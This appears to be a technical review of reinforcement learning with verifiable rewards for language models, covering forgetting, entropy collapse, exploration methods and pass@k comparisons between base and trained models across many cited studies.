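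Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dispute that most weights stay the same. The usual number format for training, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 to a weight of that size is lost in rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but nearly all of its weights changed slightly. At least in their runs, the apparent small subnetwork was a result of rounding. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is still informative, because the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined all used bfloat16, and the supervised changes were large enough not to be lost in rounding.

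*The Path Not Taken* (2025) examines the main directions of each weight matrix, which are those in which it amplifies its input most strongly. Reinforcement barely changed the strength of the amplification and rotated these directions only slightly, including in training on agent tasks with many turns and tools. The paper predicts that fine-tuning methods built around the main directions will work poorly with RLVR, but the 13-number method of Morris and colleagues works through exactly those directions, and it succeeded. Reinforcement may avoid the main directions when it is free to change any weight, but evidently it can also work through them.

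The size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well several measures accounted for forgetting in a small image-recognition task, where they could train many networks to completion. Measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much of an earlier task a network forgot. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured only on the new task, explained 96 per cent.

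### Why on-policy training forgets less

In that image task, a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. A network that already tends to answer 4 can keep doing so under reinforcement. Supervised training makes it copy the labels, so if every even digit is labelled 0, it has to switch to 0 even though 4 was also correct. Both methods reach high accuracy, but supervised training moves the network much further from where it started, and the network forgets more of its earlier task, recognising pictures of clothing.

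Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. When they used reinforcement learning, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, the model improved at its new task and its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. When they used supervised fine-tuning to reach the same level, the model lost a good part of its earlier abilities. KL divergence again predicted forgetting, though less closely than in the image task, explaining 71 per cent of the variation.

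Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting: the model learns from its own outputs, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct outputs and another that uses wrong answers from a different model. The first caused as little forgetting as GRPO, and the second caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit comes from training on the model's own outputs (on-policy data). In the image task, they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to output, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

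They also prove, under idealised conditions, that policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct policy closest to its starting point in KL divergence, which is the base model conditional on success. The proof assumes updates equivalent to filtering the model's samples and refitting it to what remains, which real training only approximates. Plain gradient ascent can end up elsewhere. In the earlier calculation with two right answers, it reached 98 per cent accuracy with a divergence of 1.26 nats from the starting model, while the minimum for that accuracy was 1.09. Still, the two figures are fairly close, and training on arbitrary labels could have moved the model much further.

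### When to reason, or how

Small weight changes could add a new skill or only change when the model uses one it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities by building the difference between two models by hand.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length. They sorted the sentences of the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. For each type, they then found a direction in the base model's activity that, when added, pushed the model towards that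 kind of reasoning.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the text while the thinking model processes the same text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the thinking model's activity determines which type of reasoning to use next, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activity. If the base model can already carry out these types of reasoning and only fails to use them at the right times, the hybrid should perform nearly as well as the thinking model.

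For four models trained by reinforcement alone, the hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base and thinking models. It did this while adjusting only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, it recovered 11 per cent. Three of the pairs share the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which makes for a fairer comparison:

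| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Checks on two of the reinforced models supported the design. Applying a random type of reasoning instead of the right one cut the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and adding random directions made the base model perform worse than it did on its own. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation gives it new ones.

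The first half of that conclusion is well supported for easy problems. On harder ones, the hybrid left about half of the largest reinforced model's gain unexplained, and new skills could account for part of that half. The thinking model also decides where to intervene throughout, so the base model's own knowledge doesn't fully explain the hybrid's success. For the models trained to imitate R1, Venhoff and colleagues accept that low recovery could reflect a weakness of their method. R1 itself owed much of its reasoning to reinforcement on a far larger base model, and the experiment can't show whether the steps that were new to its imitators were already present in that base model or were created by reinforcement.

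### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite. It tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model through 29 checkpoints of reinforcement, using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. Each feature got a score for how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen features scored about zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end. One responded to headings that break a problem into parts, another to the phrase "we can write" before a new equation, and a third to verbs such as "test" and "start". The paper presents these features as direct evidence that RLVR builds kinds of reasoning that the base model lacks.

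The evidence is weaker than that. A fourth feature responded to the standard sentence that introduces the final answer, so it more likely reflects format than reasoning. The researchers also trained the autoencoder only on the finished model, so it learned to describe that model and could have missed a skill that the early model represented differently. A feature can also become active just because the model has started to write a phrase more often.

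Results from the same paper suggest that new features need not bring new ability. When the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts, it developed 35 features specific to that training. Its average score on five benchmarks was 31.9, barely above the base model's 30.9. Training on problems of medium difficulty produced only four such features but an average of 38.1. Many of the patterns that training on the hard problems strengthened were superficial, such as the letters that label points in a geometry problem.

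### Representations that stay the same

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, asked whether reinforcement makes a model represent its own mistakes more clearly. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent across the checkpoints. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity.

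Bangera and Gupta measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen flawed example a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the errors that added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no significant trend, and it was just as steady for two other kinds of error. To check that the method could detect change, they also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance at the reasoning steps.

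So reinforcement did not change this representation. But a probe shows only that information is present, and a model could learn to use the same information better. The gain in the study was also small, at 3.3 percentage points. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement, so the study would have missed any earlier change, and the model had already been through instruction fine-tuning.

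The three interpretability studies can all be right about what they measured. A model may start to put the phrase "we can write" before its equations, which would show up as a new feature, while its internal signal for a wrong sum stays the same. A direction in the base model's activity may be able to produce subgoals long before the model sets any on its own. Whether the result is a new skill or a new use of an old one then depends partly on how finely one divides skills, since any new method of solving a problem also rearranges familiar steps.

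Experiments could test part of the disagreement. If switching off the 13 emerging features in the trained Qwen model lowered its accuracy towards the base model's, those features would be part of what made it better at mathematics. If activating them at the right moments also let the base model solve the same problems, that would favour the view that reinforcement mainly taught the model when to use them.

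## Loss of variety and exploration during training runs

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only reinforce what the model writes, so further training depends on how varied its outputs remain. In most runs, that variety shrinks early. Researchers usually track it by the average next-token entropy over a batch of rollouts, and they call a rapid fall in that average "entropy collapse".

### How one correct answer crowds out another

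Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30 per cent of its attempts and by geometry in 3 per cent, and fails in the rest. A group of eight rollouts contains on average 2.4 algebra solutions and 0.24 geometry solutions, and 78 per cent of groups contain no geometry solution. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so algebra gets ten times as much reinforcement just because it turns up more often. In a group with no geometry solution, raising the probability of algebra tends to lower the probability of geometry along with that of the failed attempts. If geometry falls to 0.3 per cent of attempts, it will appear in only 2.4 per cent of groups.

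Once the model succeeds nearly every time, most groups contain only right answers. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so training on that problem stops while geometry is still rare. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the original ratio of ten to one.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under plain GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became almost identical. The share of problems that the model solved in every rollout also kept growing, so each batch contained fewer problems it could learn from.

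A model that is nearly certain of its next token also learns more slowly. For a choice between two tokens, the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0099 at odds of 99 to 1. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) argues that entropy collapse hampers later training partly because entropy limits the size of the policy gradient.

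### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the fall in entropy in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and code without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The last 1,600 steps brought less than 7 per cent of the gain.

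In these runs, accuracy on test problems, R, closely followed the average entropy, H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, so the law implies that accuracy cannot exceed b − a. If a were 0.15 and b were 0.60, for example, accuracy would be 33 per cent at an entropy of 0.6 and 43 per cent at 0.1, and could not exceed 45 per cent. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of their Qwen runs and used it to predict the next 200. Its predictions were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve, and both constants changed smoothly with model size.

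Cui and colleagues conclude that training raises accuracy by using up entropy, and that accuracy stops improving when the entropy runs out. The good fit between the two doesn't establish this, because both change fast at first and then level off. A smooth curve could therefore relate them even if neither affected the other. Changing the entropy directly is a better test, and when Cui and colleagues did this, they saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and the model's accuracy.

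In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained each of two Qwen models with six algorithms and also found that entropy did not predict which algorithm would do best. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 71.8 per cent for plain GRPO. The law therefore seems to describe how a certain kind of run unfolds rather than set a general limit on what a low-entropy model can do. Cui and colleagues note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data.

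### Why the entropy falls

The theoretical part of Cui and colleagues' work is on firmer ground. For a small update, the change in entropy at one position in the text is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

where π(a) is the probability of token a, Δz(a) is the change in its logit, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely get the largest increases.

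If one token at a position has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.325. When training raises the more likely token's logit by 0.1, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.20 × 0.1, or 0.0198, where 2.20 is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Entropy actually falls by 0.0194. When training instead raises the rarer token's logit by 0.1, entropy rises by about 0.020.

In policy-gradient training, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely ones low advantages, and an unlikely token with a high advantage raises it. In the run that Cui and colleagues examined, the covariance between probability and advantage was large at first and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. They attribute this to calibration. A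 base model's most likely continuation is usually a good one, especially on easy problems, so rewarding success mostly reinforces continuations that were already likely, and the collapse in entropy is partly a result of good pretraining.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first step of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance term averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02 per cent.

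*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that Cui and colleagues' estimate of the entropy change relies on an unreasonable assumption that different contexts are equivalent. Cui and colleagues' practical measure does pool tokens from different contexts. Yu and colleagues avoided this pooling by computing the covariance over the full vocabulary in each context. Their method correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a typical error of 13 per cent in the size of the change.

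There is less agreement about which rollouts cause the fall in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall under genuine rewards to the suppression of incorrect reasoning. If the second account is right, some of the fall is harmless.

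### A solution too rare to sample

Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 0.001 in each rollout. A group of eight rollouts then has a 0.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of containing it. In the other 99.2 per cent of groups, a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal towards that solution, even if an attempt was one line away from it, because all failed attempts get the same score. If a different solution succeeds, training reinforces that one.

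It would take about 4,600 rollouts on that problem to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing the solution at least once, or about 46,000 if crowding-out first reduced its probability to 0.0001. Real runs use far fewer. Yu and colleagues went through 8,000 problems once, with eight rollouts each, so a solution with a probability of 0.001 had a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing during the run.

Training is much less likely to miss a rare method that works on many problems than one that only a single problem needs. If the same method could solve all 8,000 problems, and the model used it in one of every thousand attempts at each, about 64 groups would contain a success. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, each success could also make the method more likely on the others.

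### Letting rare tokens rise faster

The clipping rule in GRPO usually stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen by 20 per cent in one batch. *DAPO* points out that this mainly restrains rare tokens. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can go. *DAPO* therefore raises the limit on increases to 28 per cent. It keeps the limit on decreases at 20 per cent, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. If every batch moved a token to its upper limit, climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches under the new rule and 22 under the old one.

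Raising the upper limit kept entropy up but had only a small effect on accuracy. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and measured the average score on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30, and ignoring rollouts that reached the length limit raised this to 36. The higher upper limit then raised it to 38. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from the last technique, which replaced problems the model always or never solved with ones it sometimes solved. The gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order, and AIME has only 30 questions, so the two-point gain from the higher limit is less than one question. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used both the higher limit and the replacement of problems in prolonged training, and also found that the higher limit helped to retain entropy.

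Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of them out of the update, about 2 tokens in 10,000. KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-ranking ones. They compared both methods with plain GRPO and the higher upper limit, and averaged the accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
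| Plain GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy under plain GRPO levelled off near zero, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. The larger model gained most on the hardest tests, with its AIME 2024 score rising from 21.8 to 36.8 per cent.

These gains look less dependable in Yu and colleagues' comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov averaged 35.7 per cent over five benchmarks, while plain GRPO averaged 31.7 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov averaged 23.4 per cent, slightly below plain GRPO's 24.4 per cent, and Clip-Cov was best at 27.8 per cent. They trained each model only once per method, so luck could explain some of these differences.

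### Choosing where to explore

Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, such as the closing bracket of a formula. But after "the sum of the", a model may assign similar probabilities to "angles" and "sides", and the choice can determine the rest of the proof. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that high-entropy positions, where the next token is uncertain, tend to coincide with tokens that determine or connect logical steps. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, applied the policy gradient only to high-entropy tokens and found that this small minority accounts for most of the benefit of training.

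Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, think that ignoring low-entropy tokens can make training unstable. They keep these tokens in the update but add a KL penalty to them, which is stronger where the covariance is high. They also order the training problems by how much the model's final answers vary, starting with those where the answers vary least. In tests on models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, their method outperformed other entropy-based methods.

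In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an entropy bonus mainly at positions where the leading candidate tokens are closely matched. They count only the most probable tokens, so the bonus doesn't encourage nonsense. If entropy at the chosen positions falls below a set fraction of its early level, they add a penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored the most common answer among 8 to 32 samples. It averaged 41.6 per cent over five benchmarks, against 35.5 for plain GRPO and 38.7 for the best alternative. For single answers, the advantage over that alternative almost disappeared, at 32.7 per cent against 32.4. The method seems to help mainly when a user can sample many answers.

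Another approach is to add a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given to a problem. Song and colleagues do this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and report better accuracy with less loss of variety. Counting answers works because a mathematics problem has far fewer plausible answers than plausible solutions. Most rare answers are wrong, but the bonus makes the model try something else when its usual answer keeps failing. It can't stop algebraic solutions from replacing geometric ones in the earlier example, because both lead to the same answer.

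Adding randomness token by token can also change little more than the wording. In *LaDi-RL*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that replaces "therefore" with "so" and continues the same argument. In their system, a diffusion model first generates a block of numbers that represents a whole line of reasoning, and the language model then writes its answer from that block. Changing the block can change the approach itself. Each block gets the average reward of several answers written from it, so a good idea can still score well if one answer is badly worded. Single-attempt accuracy was higher than with token-level reinforcement learning, by 9.4 percentage points in code and 5.7 in mathematics. The system also changes how the model represents its reasoning, so better exploration may not account for the whole gain.

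### When entropy rises too far

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus proportional to entropy at every step. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for this bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01, entropy exploded. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

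A uniform bonus is risky when outputs are long. If it moves 0.1 per cent of the probability at each position to unsuitable tokens, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a solution of 10,000 tokens almost certainly contains several. Some will be harmless, but others will disrupt the argument, and the text may become incoherent.

Entropy can also grow uncontrollably without an entropy bonus. GRPO averages the loss within each rollout before averaging across rollouts, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. *DAPO* found that this weighting penalized long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly, and both entropy and output length grew. Weighting every token equally made the growth healthier.

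*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) argues that most remedies guard only against entropy collapse, although too much randomness also swamps the learning signal. It found that *DAPO*'s higher upper limit prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) describes both problems in five versions of a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. The higher limit was not enough to stabilise the fourth. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, the swings in entropy gradually shrank.

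The most severe failure in Yu and colleagues' runs also involved Clip-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its outputs had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. Because almost every rollout failed, most updates contained no difference in reward to learn from.

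### What average token entropy leaves out

Average entropy can fall even if the model explores as much as before. Yu and colleagues found that failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 of their trained models. The same was true when they compared successes and failures on the same questions, although for the two GTPO models the difference could have been chance. Suppose successful rollouts have an average entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 30 to 80 per cent, the overall average falls from 0.34 to 0.24, even though neither group's entropy has changed.

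A model with low average entropy per token can still write many different texts. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, as much as an even choice among about 148 texts. The average doesn't show whether those texts contain different ideas or the same idea in different words.

To measure variety of ideas, Yu and colleagues sorted valid correct solutions by their main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. For example, three equally common strategies count as 3, while two that split 90 to 10 count as 1.38. By this measure, every model they could assess had become less varied, but none had collapsed completely. The 3-billion-parameter models kept between 84 and 99.9 per cent of the original number, and the 7-billion-parameter models between 86 and 96 per cent. The GTPO models, whose entropy was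 near zero, kept the least at both sizes, about 85 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether each solution was valid and the problems came from a set of only 200.

Entropy is an even poorer guide to exploration within a long task. An agent that always tries ten levers in the same order has zero entropy but tries them all, while an agent that picks at random between two of the levers has an entropy of 0.69 and never tries the other eight.

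### Greedy choices in decision tasks

Schmied and colleagues studied this second kind of exploration in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They gave Google's Gemma 2 models problems like the slot machine described earlier. The models tended to commit early to whichever action had given the best rewards so far, and left up to 55 per cent of the actions untried. Pan, Liang and Lin cite the work in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) for a related weakness, that models often fail to act on what they correctly know.

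The models already showed this greediness before reinforcement fine-tuning, and they explored more after Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned them by reinforcement on their own reasoning and choices. This is consistent with giving credit over a whole rollout, because trying an unknown arm early can earn reward later in the same game, so training can reinforce it. In a mathematics problem with a single graded answer, trying a second method after the first has worked earns no further reward. The same kind of training can therefore reduce variety between rollouts and increase exploration within them.

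### How close this comes to an untested belief

The Bayesian agent described earlier never tried an unfamiliar action because it believed the action led to permanent loss. A model with collapsed entropy is in a similar position because its policy determines its data. If it no longer writes geometry solutions, its rollouts contain no evidence of where geometry would help, and sampling more groups of algebra solutions won't provide any.

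The language model and the agent avoid options for different reasons. Nothing in the model's training algorithm predicts that geometry will turn out badly. Geometry became rare because algebra was more common at the start. This doesn't lower the model's reward on that problem, since both methods earn the same reward, but it does harm later if the model meets a problem that only geometry can solve and has become less likely to try it. The agent, by contrast, passed up a better reward at every step.

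Variety is also easier to restore than the agent's willingness to experiment. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases a 1 per cent chance to about 9 per cent. This helps less when a solution depends on many rare tokens in a row, and it also makes bad tokens more likely. Developers can also train on solutions from another source or restart from an earlier checkpoint. Even the Clip-Cov run that fell to 0.2 per cent had a usable checkpoint from before the failure, at step 3,600, which Yu and colleagues used for their main comparison.

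## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

After reinforcement learning, a model can write less varied solutions and still solve every problem it solved before. To test whether it has lost any abilities, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems, let each try many times, and compare pass@k. In some studies, the trained model leads at every k, which means training has widened the range of problems it can solve. In others, the base model overtakes it at large k, so training seems to have made some problems easier for the model and left it unable to solve others.

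### Curves that cross

Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion with versions that another group had trained on mathematics using GRPO. It also tests models trained for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, but these had started from models that already followed instructions. Each model attempted each problem up to 128, 256 or 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark.

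With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one subset of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

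A model can reach the right number by luck despite a wrong argument, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions behind right answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also answered 25 correctly, with at least one sound solution for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The curves also crossed for code, where it is hard to write a program that passes a full set of tests by luck.

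Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. For two AIME problems, those solutions had low perplexity, comparable to the base model's most typical answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. But perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can have little effect on it. If five tokens in a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 0.01 each, they add only 0.023 nats to the average loss per token, but they make the whole solution ten billion times less likely.

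Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation, unlike current reinforcement learning, can add new reasoning patterns. But R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the Qwen model learned may have come from reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

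Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, and these runs show that the narrowing developed gradually. The table gives the results of GRPO on 821 held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Models trained with three of the six algorithms in the paper scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on these problems, and all six did so on the easier MATH500. The paper's general claim that base models always score higher at large k is therefore stronger than its own data support.

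Low entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, pass@k can't fall below the base model's, so this run must not have reached that optimum.

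Some reported crossings depend on very small differences in score. In Verma's book on small-scale training, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test the size of AIME, that drop would be one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

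The main contrary evidence is *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks including mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep training stable, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model. On some tasks, including certain logic puzzles, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

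The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. On some benchmarks, especially in mathematics, where the model was already strong, performance at large k stayed flat or fell. On others, performance rose early and then levelled off, and on a third group, including programming tasks, it kept rising as training went on. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so *ProRL* shows what long reinforcement learning can add to a distilled model, which may differ from what it adds to a base model.

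*ProRL* and Yue and colleagues can both be right. A model pretrained on millions of mathematics problems has many ways to solve a new one, and reinforcement learning can remove some of them. The same model may have no working approach to an unusual puzzle, so there is little for the training to remove.

### Overtraining

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 is what we should expect from standard training, even when the model is also learning to solve new problems. For a problem with success rate p, a small improvement in p raises pass@k at the rate

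k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. So once the model solves a problem in even one of every eight rollouts, further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256. The training can still make the model favour one solution over others, and because the model uses the same weights for all problems, that can reduce its performance on other problems.

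In the main run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on about 7,500 problems 20 times. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so most of the later training was on problems it had nearly mastered. Average pass@1 on two held-out benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth pass, so stopping after the fifth would have kept nearly all of the gain. Over the same period, pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

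Yuan and colleagues then tracked individual problems. The base model had failed to solve 265 of 976 held-out problems in 256 attempts each. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of these, but by the end of training it solved only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Chance alone can make a problem look newly solved or newly lost. Suppose training leaves a model's success rate on a problem unchanged, and 256 attempts before training and 256 after produce one success in total. That success is equally likely to fall in either set, so half the time the problem will look newly solved. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is only 3 per cent. Only three of the 38 problems gained by the end of training had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost, counting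 the base model's successes for those. The evidence for losses is therefore much firmer than the evidence for gains. Noise alone would also produce about as many gains as losses, but there were four times as many losses.

An experiment supports the overtraining account more directly. Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Standard GRPO would provide no training signal from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a negative reward. The model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, even though this training included no correct answers. Lowering the probability of the model's usual wrong answers left more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

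Their full method also trains, with less weight, on problems with one to three successes in eight attempts, and ignores the rest. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model's, while standard GRPO's fell below. So the method mostly prevents losses, and its single-attempt accuracy is somewhat lower than GRPO's. All these results come from single runs with one set of training problems. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also relies mainly on penalties for wrong answers, and gives extra reward to right answers that are rare within their group. It reports higher pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks.

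### Why rarely solved problems are the ones at risk

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. Its pass@256 is 92 per cent, but 92 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain no right answer. GRPO gets no signal from the problem in those groups, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights. If those updates happen to reduce the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@256 drops to 23 per cent, while pass@1 drops by only 0.9 percentage points.

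Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the crossing of the curves to problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10 per cent of attempts. Zhou proposes giving the base model eight attempts at each training problem. If any attempt succeeds, training on that problem proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, a KL penalty towards the base model replaces the reward for that problem.

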